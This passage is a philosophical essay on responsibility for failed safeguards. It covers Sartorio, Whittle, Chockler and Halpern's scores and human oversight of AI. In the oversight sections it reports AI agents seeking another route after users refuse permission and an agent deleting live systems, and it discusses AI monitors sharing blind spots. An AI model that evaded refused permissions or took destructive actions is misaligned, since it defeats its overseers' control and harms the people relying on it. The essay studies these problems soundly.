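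Sartorio argues that certainty doesn't explain the difference between the cases, even though Ben could have changed his mind and a jammed mechanism was certain to fail. A rock that hits a window by a fluke breaks it just as much as one thrown by a reliable machine. And even if something had made it certain that Ben would ignore his button, Ada would still be responsible.

Whittle rejects premise 3. She thinks the truth of a causal claim depends on context, particularly on which alternatives are worth taking seriously. It was Ben's job to press button B, and he could have done so until the last second. A good causal model of Two Buttons therefore has a variable for each button and counts both failures as causes. But a jammed button tends to stay jammed until a mechanic frees it, so in Two Buttons-One Stuck one may treat the jam as part of the background, in which case nothing Ada does makes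 a difference. On this account, Ada is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons because she was a cause of it, which keeps the usual link between responsibility and causation.

This looks like choosing the model to get the desired answer. Whittle replies that one can defend the choice by citing people's duties, their abilities and how likely they were to act, without assuming anything about who is responsible for the explosion.

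But the account becomes less convincing when someone has a duty to do something they are unlikely to do. In *Lazy Two Buttons*, Ben is so lazy that there is no chance he will press the button. Whittle still counts his pressing it as a serious alternative, because he had a duty to press it. The mechanism was also supposed to press button B, so it is not obvious why the model should leave out the possibility that it works properly. Whittle concedes in a note that on Menzies's version of the theory, the natural starting point is that both buttons work, which would treat the two cases alike. She suggests that one could instead start from a working mechanism and an inactive Ada, but this again depends on a judgement about which comparison is right.

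She also says that Ada's inaction is no longer a cause if Ada knows that Ben will never press his button. But the buttons work the same way whatever Ada knows, so it is more natural to say that her knowledge changes whether she behaved badly.

| | Two Buttons | Two Buttons-One Stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Sartorio | Ada did not cause the explosion but is responsible for it | Ada neither caused the explosion nor is responsible for it |
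| Whittle | Ada caused the explosion and is responsible for it | Ada neither caused the explosion nor is responsible for it |
| Moore | Ada neither caused the explosion nor is responsible for it | Ada neither caused the explosion nor is responsible for it |

The three views disagree about Ada only when another careless person is involved. When the mechanism jams, all three imply that she is not responsible for the explosion.

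### Responsibility for a joint failure

If neither Ada's failure nor Ben's caused the explosion, something about the buttons still did. Sartorio compares the case to a concertgoer who sits still instead of clapping after a wonderful performance, which makes a man called Jim think the concertgoer is rude. Clapping requires moving both hands, and moving only one would not have changed Jim's mind. The failure to move both hands together therefore caused Jim's belief.

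Likewise, the explosion happened because at least one of Ada and Ben failed to press their button. The cause was not that both failed, since either failure alone would have been enough to cause it.

The joint failure was a cause and Ada's failure was not, which may seem odd because her failure guarantees the joint failure. Sartorio gives a parallel in which Suzy learns that people are mortal and cries because her grandfather will die one day. She doesn't know that he has just died of a heart attack. His death guarantees that he was mortal, but Suzy cried because he was mortal, not because he had died.

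Sartorio then replaces the usual principle with "Causal Transmits Moral", which holds that if a person is responsible for an outcome, it is because they are responsible for something that caused it. That something is usually the person's own act or omission, but it can be a joint failure. Ada is responsible for the joint failure in Two Buttons because it depended entirely on the bad conduct of people, namely Ada and Ben. Her responsibility passes from the joint failure to the explosion.

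In Two Buttons-One Stuck, the failure to press both buttons again causes the explosion, but that failure was partly mechanical. Sartorio thinks Ada is therefore probably not responsible for the failure, so her responsibility for the explosion can't come from it. Sartorio gives little support for the claim that the mechanical part removes Ada's responsibility. She writes that it "somehow" seems to do so, and leaves the full explanation to a theory of moral luck.

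The joint failure is also an unusual sort of cause, because it is the fact that one thing or another happened. In *A good cause*, Sartorio (2023) defends such "disjunctive" causes with a variation on Sharks. A swimmer called Lazy decides not to rescue a drowning child, and at the same moment a second person, Sharky, releases sharks to stop any rescue. Neither knows about the other. Lazy could not have saved the child, and Sharky's sharks never had anyone to stop, so neither person contributed to the death. Sartorio holds that the combination of the two cannot have been the cause either, because a whole cannot contribute if none of its parts does. But the child would have lived if Lazy had tried and Sharky had not released the sharks, that is, if the disjunction "Lazy did not try or Sharky released the sharks" had been false.

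Some philosophers think an "either-or" fact is too unnatural to cause anything. Sartorio replies that omissions are also either-or facts. Lazy's failure to swim out amounts to his eating an ice cream, reading a book, dancing, or doing anything else that is not a rescue. Even if such facts are not strictly causes, they can still explain why the child died, and she thinks this is enough for responsibility.

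Allowing disjunctive causes creates a new problem. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's hits it first and breaks it. The window would have broken without Suzy's throw, but not if neither of them had thrown. So "Suzy or Billy threw a rock" may seem a better candidate for the cause, although only Suzy is to blame for the broken window. Sartorio therefore uses disjunctive causes only where no individual's conduct explains the outcome. Here Suzy's throw explains it, because her rock hit the window.

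This restriction is sensible, but to apply it we must already know whether an individual's failure explains the outcome, which is what a defender of the NESS test disputes in Ada's case. Sartorio also suggests that Lazy and Sharky are responsible for the disjunctive fact partly because each behaved in a way that guaranteed it. The same is true of Ada when the button jams, and Sartorio admits that this cannot be the full explanation.

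### Why a jam might be an excuse

Sartorio regards the jam as a case of moral luck, in which circumstances outside people's control affect what they are responsible for. Suppose someone shoots at an enemy, a gust of wind deflects the bullet, and lightning kills the enemy at the same moment. The shooter is responsible for trying to kill the enemy but not for the death. Similarly, Ada is responsible for not trying to prevent the explosion but, by good luck, not for the explosion itself.

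Most philosophers who discuss Sharks judge John in the same way. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, says that John may be responsible for deciding not to bother and for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, because he could not have saved the child. Clarke proposes a general condition: people are responsible for not doing something only if they would have been able to do it had they intended to. (He makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability, such as someone who released the sharks the day before.)

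This condition explains why Ada is not responsible when the button jams. But Ada could not have prevented the explosion in Two Buttons either, so a condition based only on ability would seem to excuse her there too. Sartorio needs to explain why a mechanical obstacle excuses Ada but Ben's neglect does not.

Byrd (2007), in *Moral responsibility and omissions*, offers one possible reason, using *Penned-in Sharks*, another of John Martin Fischer and Ravizza's examples. This time the sharks are in a pen, and a man will release them if anyone attempts a rescue. John does not attempt one, so the man does nothing. Fischer and Ravizza think John is responsible for the child's death in this case. Swenson (2016), in *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions*, explains that Byrd's rule is to imagine John jumping in while no other rational agent makes a choice they did not actually make.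 The man did not actually open the pen, so it stays shut and John saves the child. The rule does not exclude natural obstacles, so in the original *Sharks* the animals still attack and John is not responsible.

Whittle complains that Byrd does not explain why it matters whether the obstacle is a rational agent. Swenson also offers a counterexample, in which an evil observer would have given John an irresistible urge to stay on the beach if he had seriously considered a rescue. Swenson then replaces the observer with a phobia of water that John does not know he has and that would have had the same effect. Neither the observer nor the phobia actually influences John. Swenson expects few philosophers to think John responsible in one case and not the other, but Byrd's rule treats the two cases differently. Clarke likewise thinks it makes no difference whether a man would have opened the pen or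 an excited shark would have rammed the gate, and he holds that John is not responsible for failing to save the child in either case.

Byrd's rule also seems unlikely to help with Two Buttons. We can leave out the intervention by the man with the pen because he did not actually intervene, but Ben did choose to keep reading. If Ada had pressed her button and Ben had still kept reading, the chemical would have exploded anyway.

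Whittle uses another example, *Full Shark*, to argue that it does not matter whether the obstacle is natural. The only shark in the water is Sharon, who is old, lazy and full after a big dinner. There is a slim chance she would have eaten John, but he would probably have reached the child. John does seem responsible for the child's death here, although the obstacle is as natural as before. Whittle suggests that responsibility depends instead on how likely the obstacle was to prevent the rescue.

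That seems right about Sharon, but Sartorio can agree. A shark that probably would not have attacked does not excuse John, because he had a good chance of saving the child. Full Shark leaves open whether an obstacle that was certain to prevent the rescue should count differently when it is another person's neglect.

In *Responsibility without Causation, Luck, and Dying of Thirst*, Talbert discusses a version of the thirsty traveller case in which one enemy replaces the water in the traveller's canteen with salt and a second enemy steals the canteen. Talbert cannot see how the first enemy's responsibility could change if lightning had destroyed the canteen instead, so he is less sure that the first enemy is responsible for the death in either version. Sartorio notes that a person who does not believe in moral luck could still accept premise 1 by holding Ada responsible for the explosion in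 both button cases.

Other philosophers question whether John's inability should excuse him. Clarke describes a case in which Matthew rescues a drowning child of his own accord. Someone monitoring his thoughts would have forced him to do it if he had seriously considered not doing so. Matthew could not have done otherwise, but he still seems responsible for saving the child. If a person can be responsible for an unavoidable action, it is not obvious why an unavoidable omission should be different. Cyr, in *Semicompatibilism and Moral Responsibility for Actions and Omissions*, argues that philosophers who accept such examples should adopt the same requirements for responsibility for actions and omissions. Palmer and Liu also argue against treating the two differently, without relying on any theory of what omissions are. If they are right, John's inability to save the child does not by itself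 show that he is not responsible for the death.

### The pharmacist and the stuck valve

Suppose that a nurse, rather than an automatic valve, has to clamp the line when the pharmacist presses "stop", and both the nurse and the pharmacist are reading magazines. This case has the same structure as Two Buttons. On Sartorio's view, both are responsible for the overdose, and neither can use the other's failure as an excuse.

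With the automatic valve back in place and seized through nobody's fault, the case is Two Buttons-One Stuck. The pharmacist is then not responsible for the overdose. Whittle and Moore get the same result by different routes, so this conclusion does not depend on whether Sartorio is right that responsibility and causation come apart. It does depend on the view that people are not responsible for failing to prevent what they could not have prevented. (If someone's carelessness was behind the seized valve, the case looks more like Two Buttons again.)

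The pharmacist is still to blame for ignoring a patient in danger and for not trying to stop the pump. Suppose three pharmacists each read magazines through a night shift. The first has a pump with a working valve, and a patient is injured because nobody presses "stop". The second has a pump with a seized valve, and a patient suffers the same injury, which pressing "stop" would not have prevented. No overdose occurs during the third pharmacist's shift. Only the first is responsible for an injury, but all three were equally careless, so a hospital that disciplines only the first punishes bad luck as well as carelessness.

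Talbert would go further. He is drawn to the view that people deserve blame for the attitudes they show in their choices, whatever happens next. He asks what the traveller's family would gain by learning which enemy caused the traveller's death. The family could already blame both enemies for what they chose to do, and he doubts that the answer would justify stronger blame. The injured patient's family could say the same about the second pharmacist. Whittle thinks that people are responsible for outcomes, but also denies that being responsible for more bad events automatically makes someone more blameworthy.

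This remaining blame depends partly on what the pharmacist knew. A pharmacist who didn't know that the valve had seized had strong reason to press "stop", while one who knew had no reason to press it but strong reason to call for help.

Real valves may also stick only some of the time. In Whittle's *Chancy Stuck Button*, the automatic mechanism had a 30% chance of working. If it still had that chance when the pharmacist should have pressed "stop", doing so would have cut the risk of an overdose from 100% to 70%. In that case, the pharmacist gave up a real chance of saving the patient, and Whittle would be willing to hold them responsible for the overdose. If the valve had already seized for good, the earlier 30% chance makes no difference. An investigator would therefore need to know both how often valves of that type seize and when this one did.

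The same excuse can arise when a reviewer checks only what the machine flags. Suppose the dose checker fails to flag an order for a tenfold overdose while the pharmacist who should be waiting for flags is asleep. An attentive pharmacist would have missed the overdose too. The sleeping pharmacist was careless, but is in much the same position as John on the beach.

The excuse that the harm would have happened anyway is weaker for a reviewer who acted than for one who failed to act. Whittle discusses an example in which Elizabeth launches a missile that destroys a city. If she hadn't, Carla would have launched one with the same result. Elizabeth is still responsible, because her missile destroyed the city. Similarly, a pharmacist who presses "approve" and sends an overdose to the ward cannot escape responsibility by showing that a colleague would have approved it a minute later.

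None of this excuses a reviewer who could have prevented the harm on their own. Suppose the dose checker has no entry for a drug and passes an order for 50 milligrams, and the pharmacist, who sees every order and could cancel it, does not read it. The patient would have been safe if the pharmacist had read the order and cancelled it. Sartorio accepts that Ada's failure would have been a cause if pressing button A alone had been enough to prevent the explosion. Premise 2 would then be false, so the argument would not apply. The pharmacist's failure was likewise a cause of the overdose, and the pharmacist is responsible for it if they also had a fair chance to notice the error.

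So it is not enough for a reviewer to point out that the machine failed too. Even when preventing harm requires both safeguards to work, that excuse may rarely apply. In the earlier example, the pharmacist was careless in ten of the 19 overdoses that got through. In nine of those ten, the valve worked, so pressing "stop" would have saved the patient.

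## Dividing responsibility among the people behind the safeguards

In the one remaining case of the ten, the valve was also stuck, and whether the pharmacist has an excuse depends partly on why. An engineer chose the valve's material, a technician was supposed to test it every month, and a manager decided that the ward could rely on it. People also make decisions that affect how software behaves. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that deletes a company's live systems. People defined the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use.

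Suppose the technician signed the inspection form without testing the valve, and a test would have led the hospital to replace it. In that case two people neglected their jobs, as in Two Buttons, with the technician in Ben's place. The technician's mistake came first, so pressing "stop" was already useless when the alarm sounded, but this makes no difference, because Ada's button was also useless given what Ben did. If Sartorio is right, the pharmacist and the technician are both responsible for the overdose.

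Suppose the valve seized because of a hairline flaw in the metal that no reasonable inspection would have found. People designed, bought and installed the valve, but none of them did anything wrong, so the case is still Two Buttons-One Stuck and the pharmacist is still excused. To remove that excuse, an investigator has to find someone who behaved badly, not just someone who was involved. Every valve has a designer, so counting mere involvement would bring back the Queen of England problem.

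A control can also fail to stop an overdose while working as intended. A hospital committee might set the dose checker to flag only doses above twelve times the normal dose, because a lower limit produced hundreds of false alarms a day. A tenfold overdose would then get through because of the committee's decision. But any limit lets some bad orders through, so the committee is at fault only if its choice of twelve was unreasonable given what it knew.

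### The problem of many hands

An investigator who follows the valve's history may end up with a dozen names and no obvious culprit. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. He wrote that when many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it.

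Responsibility is even harder to divide when the dose checker is a trained model, because there may be no line of code that someone got wrong. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes a trained model as many hands folded into a single artifact, because each output draws on all the contributions at once. The supplier may also know what data the model learned from but not that the ward treats newborns, while the hospital may know about the newborns but not the data. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act gives duties to each company in the chain, but in practice assumes that those at the end can manage the risks using their suppliers' assurances.

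Thompson thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early. In *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017), he rejects the common organisational excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because, like Sartorio on Ada and Ben, he thinks it would excuse everyone. He therefore adopts a test of causation that resembles the Restatement's rule for multiple sufficient causes.

He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, many people contributed to Waymo's cars passing school buses in Austin, but far fewer decided to refuse the school district's request to keep the cars off the road during bus hours.

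Thompson accepts that this approach has a limit. The harm from a disaster can exceed what the individual mistakes seem to account for, even when added together. One response is to hold the organisation responsible. This is *collective* responsibility, which belongs to the group itself, whereas *shared* responsibility belongs to several individuals who are each responsible for the same harm, as Ada and Ben are on Sartorio's view. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that company law already does something like this by making the firm liable as a single legal entity, instead of its individual employees.

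A group can make a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose three managers must decide whether to switch on the AI ordering system, and the hospital's rules require it to be both accurate and easy to supervise. The first manager thinks it is both. The second thinks it is only accurate, and the third thinks it is only easy to supervise. If they vote on each requirement separately, both pass two to one, and the hospital switches on a system that two of the three managers oppose.

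Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a theorem by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about decision procedures of this kind. If a procedure always leaves some individual responsible for the outcome, and never makes different people responsible for different features of it, then a single person must be making the decision, an arrangement few hospitals would want for every committee.

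Thompson accepts holding organisations responsible but objects to stopping there. If only the hospital is responsible, the technician who skipped the test is treated the same as the nurse who reported the sticky valve. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to assign individual blame. Its report cited a "failure of imagination", among other things, but no one can tell from that phrase whose job to redesign.

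His remedy is to name, in advance, people who must monitor how the organisation works and recommend changes. If they neglect this, everyone will know whom to blame. He admits that this adds more people who share responsibility. The overseers also need independence and inside knowledge, and much of that knowledge comes from friendships with the people they oversee.

### The responsibility gap

With many hands, the difficulty is to find the responsible people. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that with some machines there may be none to find. He described a "responsibility gap", in a passage quoted by *The Start Button Problem* (2025), as a situation in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. For a dose checker that keeps learning from the hospital's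 orders, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Someone usually meets this condition with an ordinary machine. As *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) explains, we typically hold the operator responsible when the machine works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer when it does not.
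3. A learning machine changes its own behaviour, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does.
5. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
6. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or live with the gap, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026).

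*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" that comes from treating an AI system as a partial agent. It argues that the system cannot bear any responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the system. But Matthias also assigns no responsibility to the machine. He argues that the people lack control, so a reply to him has to show that they have it. Medsker and Virmani's point about the human choices behind every system doesn't show this either, because someone can contribute to an outcome without controlling it.

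A better reply is that the first premise is too strict. Thompson argues that executives who did not foresee a particular subordinate's mistake still cannot plead ignorance if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Nobody can predict which dosing error a learning dose checker will miss, but the hospital can measure how often it misses one, and knows that the checker will change. That is a good reason to have a pharmacist read every order. If the hospital does not do this and an overdose gets through, its managers may well be responsible.

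This still leaves kinds of error that nobody had reason to expect. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with what remains. It also describes Goetze's proposal that people can bear vicarious responsibility for a system they are morally entangled with. *The Start Button Problem* finds no consensus on any solution to the moral problem and notes that legal rules often avoid it by adopting a convention.

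The deflationists seem right about isolated surprises. If nobody is responsible for the hairline flaw in the valve, it is not especially troubling if nobody is responsible for an equally unforeseeable software error. If such surprises become common, the people who use the software can no longer say they had no reason to expect one.

### Does responsibility shrink when more people share it?

Dividing responsibility suggests there is a fixed amount of it, so each person's share shrinks as more people become involved. Indiana University's *Who Is Responsible* tests this idea on Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery", in which villagers stone one of their neighbours to death. The village has about 300 members, so equal shares would make each of them responsible for 1/300 of a murder. A murderer's share would be even smaller if he recruited a million people to each drop one grain of sand into a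 pit where the victim is trapped. *Who Is Responsible* concludes that everyone who knowingly takes part is fully responsible.

That argument is about people who act together, and the pharmacist and the technician had no common plan. But the fixed-sum view is also hard to defend for people who act separately. In one hypothetical hospital, a pharmacist could have cancelled an overdose but did not bother to read the order. In a second, two pharmacists could each have cancelled an overdose, but neither bothered to read the order. Each of them had as much power to save the patient as the pharmacist in the first hospital, so it is hard to see why either should be only half as responsible because the other was lazy too.

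Compensation is different because the patient's loss is a fixed amount that the parties may have to divide. Giving each person a smaller share of responsibility is also easier to justify when neither could have prevented the harm alone.

### Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposes a measure of responsibility that treats a narrow election win differently from a unanimous one. If a candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner was decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter seems less responsible for the result.

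They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. Each supporter scores 1 in the 6–5 election and 1/6 in the 11–0 one.

| What failed | Other changes needed (k) | Score of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards, either of which would have sufficed | 0 | 1 |
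| Two safeguards, both of which were needed | 1 | 1/2 |
| n safeguards, all of which were needed | n − 1 | 1/n |

If either the pharmacist or the dose checker could have blocked the order, the overdose depends on each failure, so each scores 1. With the pump, the overdose would depend on the pharmacist's failure only after one other change, a working valve, so that failure scores 1/2. The stuck valve scores 1/2 for the same reason. When the pharmacist depends on alerts, a missing flag scores 1 if the pharmacist would have acted on it. If the pharmacist was asleep, the missing flag and the pharmacist's being asleep each score 1/2.

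The scores don't have to add up to 1 or any other fixed total. Two failures can score 1 each, although other people's failures can still lower someone's score.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) gives a forest fire example whose scores may seem to contradict those for failed safeguards. Lightning and an arsonist's match score 1/2 each if either was enough to start the fire, and 1 each if the fire needed both. The scores for failed safeguards are the reverse because lightning and matches produce the harm, while safeguards prevent it. The scores also reverse when safeguards succeed. If the pharmacist and the dose checker would each have blocked an overdose alone, each scores only 1/2 for the patient's safety. Chockler and Halpern suggest using low scores of this kind as a sign that a system can keep working after losing a part.

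### Blame as expected responsibility

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is a person's expected degree of responsibility given their beliefs before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

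Suppose the pharmacist with the magazine thought the valve was 90% likely to work. If it worked, ignoring the alarm would score 1, and if it was stuck, 1/2. The degree of blame is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95.

This number is the same whether or not the valve was stuck, which fits the earlier point that a hospital should not treat equally careless pharmacists differently because of luck.

The measure also helps divide responsibility among the people behind the valve. An engineer who had no reason to suspect a hairline flaw gets a degree of blame close to 0. So does the technician who skipped the test, if we use the technician's actual beliefs. But Chockler and Halpern say we can instead use what a person should have known. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, without checking for the condition. The doctor's blame is 0 based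 on the doctor's actual beliefs, but high based on what the doctor would have believed after checking. Using what the technician would have believed after the test makes the technician's blame high too. The formula does not determine which beliefs to use, so people can still disagree about that.

### Can an organisation dilute everyone's share?

An organisation can protect its staff from high scores by adding safeguards only if prevention then depends on more things going right. In that case, each of n failures can score as little as 1/n. If the hospital instead adds backups that could each stop an overdose alone, and all of them fail, every failure still scores 1.

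Suppose the pump stops only if five people all press "stop", and each of them fails one time in ten, independently of the others. If all five fail, each scores 1/5. But the pump fails to stop about 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), compared with 19% when it needed two safeguards. Usually only one or two of the five people will have failed, and someone who was the only one to fail scores 1. A careless person who knew these odds would have a degree of blame of about 0.82, not much below the 0.95 for two safeguards. If the pump needed a hundred people, the degree of blame would drop to about 0.1, but the pump would almost never stop.

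The hospital would not necessarily lower its own score by neglecting more controls. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) sets out a version of the measure that counts all of one party's failures together. If five controls were all needed, and the hospital neglected four and the pharmacist neglected the fifth, the hospital scores 4/5 and the pharmacist 1/5. The pharmacist still benefits from the hospital's neglect, which critics of the fixed-sum view object to.

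Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that a person can get a lower responsibility score because they would have done further wrong. An assassin who poisons someone's water, and would have tried again later if the first attempt had not gone ahead, scores 1/2, while one who would have tried only once scores 1. Likewise, a pharmacist who ignored one alarm would score less if they would have ignored the next one too. They correct this by leaving a party's own further misdeeds out of the count, so that both assassins score 1.

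### How the model affects the score

The scores also depend on which causal model the investigator uses. If the investigator treats the seized valve as a fixed part of the background, pressing "stop" could not have helped, and the pharmacist scores 0. If the investigator treats the valve as something that could have worked, the pharmacist scores 1/2. Whittle and Sartorio disagree about this choice, and the measure does not settle it. The pharmacist's 1/2 also stays the same whether the valve seized through neglect or through an unforeseeable flaw, although on Sartorio's view that difference decides whether the pharmacist has an excuse.

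Even counting the failures can be difficult. Ghanem (2026) argues in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that AI tools built on the same model or training data tend to miss the same errors. Suppose the pump shuts off only if the pharmacist and four AI monitors all signal it to stop, and the monitors share a model with a blind spot. An investigator who counts four separate monitor failures would assign the pharmacist 1/5 of the responsibility, but one who counts a single faulty model would assign the pharmacist 1/2, because correcting that model would have fixed all four monitors.

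Halpern regards this dependence as an advantage because it makes people argue about which model better describes the world. That is reasonable, but a defendant will prefer the model with the longest list of failures. Evidence can help decide between models. When one system writes software and another checks it, Ghanem proposes comparing how often the checker misses the writer's errors with how often it misses errors planted independently. A higher rate for the writer's errors suggests that the two systems share a weakness, which would be a reason not to count their failures as separate.

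Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests 1/2ᵏ as one alternative. If all five safeguards had to work to prevent the harm, each would then get 1/16 instead of 1/5. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) objects that the original measure ignores how many ways there were to prevent the harm. Suppose the pump stops only if the pharmacist presses "stop" and at least one of two valves closes, and all three fail. Each failure scores 1/2, although the pump could not have stopped without the pharmacist.

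The proposed alternative uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It takes every order in which the three failures could be corrected one at a time and counts how often each correction is the one that stops the pump. The pharmacist's correction stops it in four of the six orders and each valve's in one, so the pharmacist gets 2/3 of the responsibility and each valve 1/6. The valves' shares seem fairer, but the shares always add up to 1, so responsibility again has a fixed sum.

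Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, since their measure shows how close a failure came to being decisive. Another standard is whether each failure was enough to cause the harm by itself. In the pump case, either failure alone was enough to keep the drug flowing, but in the case of the pharmacist and the dose checker, the harm required both failures. This standard would therefore give the pharmacist at the pump the higher score. Bernstein argues in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility* that the leading theories of causation cannot capture the differences between people's contributions that matter morally. Two reasonable standards rank the same pharmacists in opposite orders, which gives some support to that view.

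## When a reviewer can fairly be blamed for missing an error

If a pharmacist could have cancelled an overdose and did not, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives that failure a responsibility score of 1. The score does not depend on whether the pharmacist had a realistic chance of spotting the error, and a pharmacist who reviews 400 orders an hour has nine seconds for each.

### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

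*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four things a reviewer needs to reduce risk effectively.

The reviewer needs *causal power*, which means some action open to them would change the result. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option", so the pharmacist whose valve has seized lacks this power. A pharmacist who can stop an order only by halting all dispensing does have it, even though that option is unattractive. People who supervise AI agents may have less of this power than they think. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents look for another route after a user refuses permission.

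*Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. The pharmacist does not need to understand how the AI system works, but does need to see the dose and the patient's weight. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and files, and in 31 of them the permission prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a user might have to approve a routine-looking script called setup.py without seeing what its code will do.

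*Self-control* means the reviewer can decide what to do and then do it, including staying attentive. Severe lack of sleep can take this away, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind would wander.

A reviewer with *fitting intentions* wants to prevent harm. A hospital can accidentally weaken these intentions by requiring a pharmacist to write a report after cancelling an order but not after approving one. The pharmacist may then let a doubtful order through because they could not easily justify stopping it.

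On this account, power, knowledge and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. Good intentions help a review work, but a reviewer can be responsible without them. A pharmacist who lets an overdose through to spite the prescribing doctor is a terrible safeguard but fully responsible. Bad intentions add to the blame, while a lack of power, knowledge or self-control reduces it. Reviewers seem to feel some of this themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash.

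The account fits less well when it takes two people to prevent the harm, as with the pharmacist and the nurse who were both reading magazines. On a strict reading, neither of them meets the power condition, so neither is responsible. Moore would accept that result, but Sartorio would not. Sterz and colleagues let several people share responsibility only when each person meets all the conditions. However, they deliberately don't specify how much power is "sufficient", so the condition could be read more generously, as requiring only that the pharmacist was able to do their part.

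### Noticing the error and failing to notice it

Suppose a pharmacist reads an order for 50 milligrams, realises that the dose is ten times too high, and leaves the order alone to avoid an argument with the consultant. This pharmacist had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent the patient's injury, and has very little defence.

If not knowing about an error were always an excuse, it would excuse the laziest reviewers most completely, because they never look. The usual answer is to trace the ignorance back to a time when the reviewer knew enough to check. The pharmacist who opened a magazine never noticed the dose, but knew that orders were arriving and that one of them might be dangerous. Chockler and Halpern's doctor, who prescribed a drug without checking for high blood pressure, is to blame for much the same reason.

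Some lapses cannot be traced to an earlier decision. A pharmacist may read every line of an order with reasonable care and still see 5 where the screen shows 50. It is fair to say the pharmacist should have caught the error if attentive pharmacists almost always do, because the slip then suggests that this one was not paying attention. But if attentive pharmacists miss one such order in ten, each of them will eventually miss one.

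A reviewer can fairly be blamed for missing an error if it was their job to look, ordinary attention would probably have revealed the error, and they paid less attention than that by choice or out of indifference.

| What the pharmacist did | Is the pharmacist to blame? |
|---|---|
| Saw the overdose and left it | Yes |
| Suspected a problem and avoided checking | Yes, almost as much |
| Read a magazine and never looked | Yes, for choosing not to look |
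| Read the order carefully and overlooked a digit | Little or not at all |
| Read a screen that did not show the dose | No, unless they knew about the gap and kept quiet |

### How well people do the job

How much an attentive person would catch is a question for experiments, and the results are not encouraging.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less the operator knows about the situation when they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents. Later researchers wrote of "learned carelessness", which can develop when people neglect their checks for some time and nothing bad happens. But Sterz and colleagues point out that it can be rational to turn to other tasks when a machine nearly always works.

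*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports a test in which 96 people monitored several automated displays. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. This is a problem for someone who reviews doses after an automated checker, because a miss, unlike a false alarm, gives the reviewer nothing to look at. People did worse when they were busy, but their performance hardly changed with the reliability of the display, so complacency does not simply rise as machines improve.

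In a trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The researchers told them that the AI had achieved 96% accuracy in validation, but its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

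The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58% on the last ten recordings, for which every AI recommendation was wrong. There were only two possible answers, so the physicians followed the wrong advice about 42% of the time. Afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

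Half of the physicians had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. This technique is meant to keep people thinking for themselves, but it did not help. In the last ten recordings, this group scored 52% and the others scored 65%. Their unaided answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so some of them changed a correct answer after seeing the AI's.

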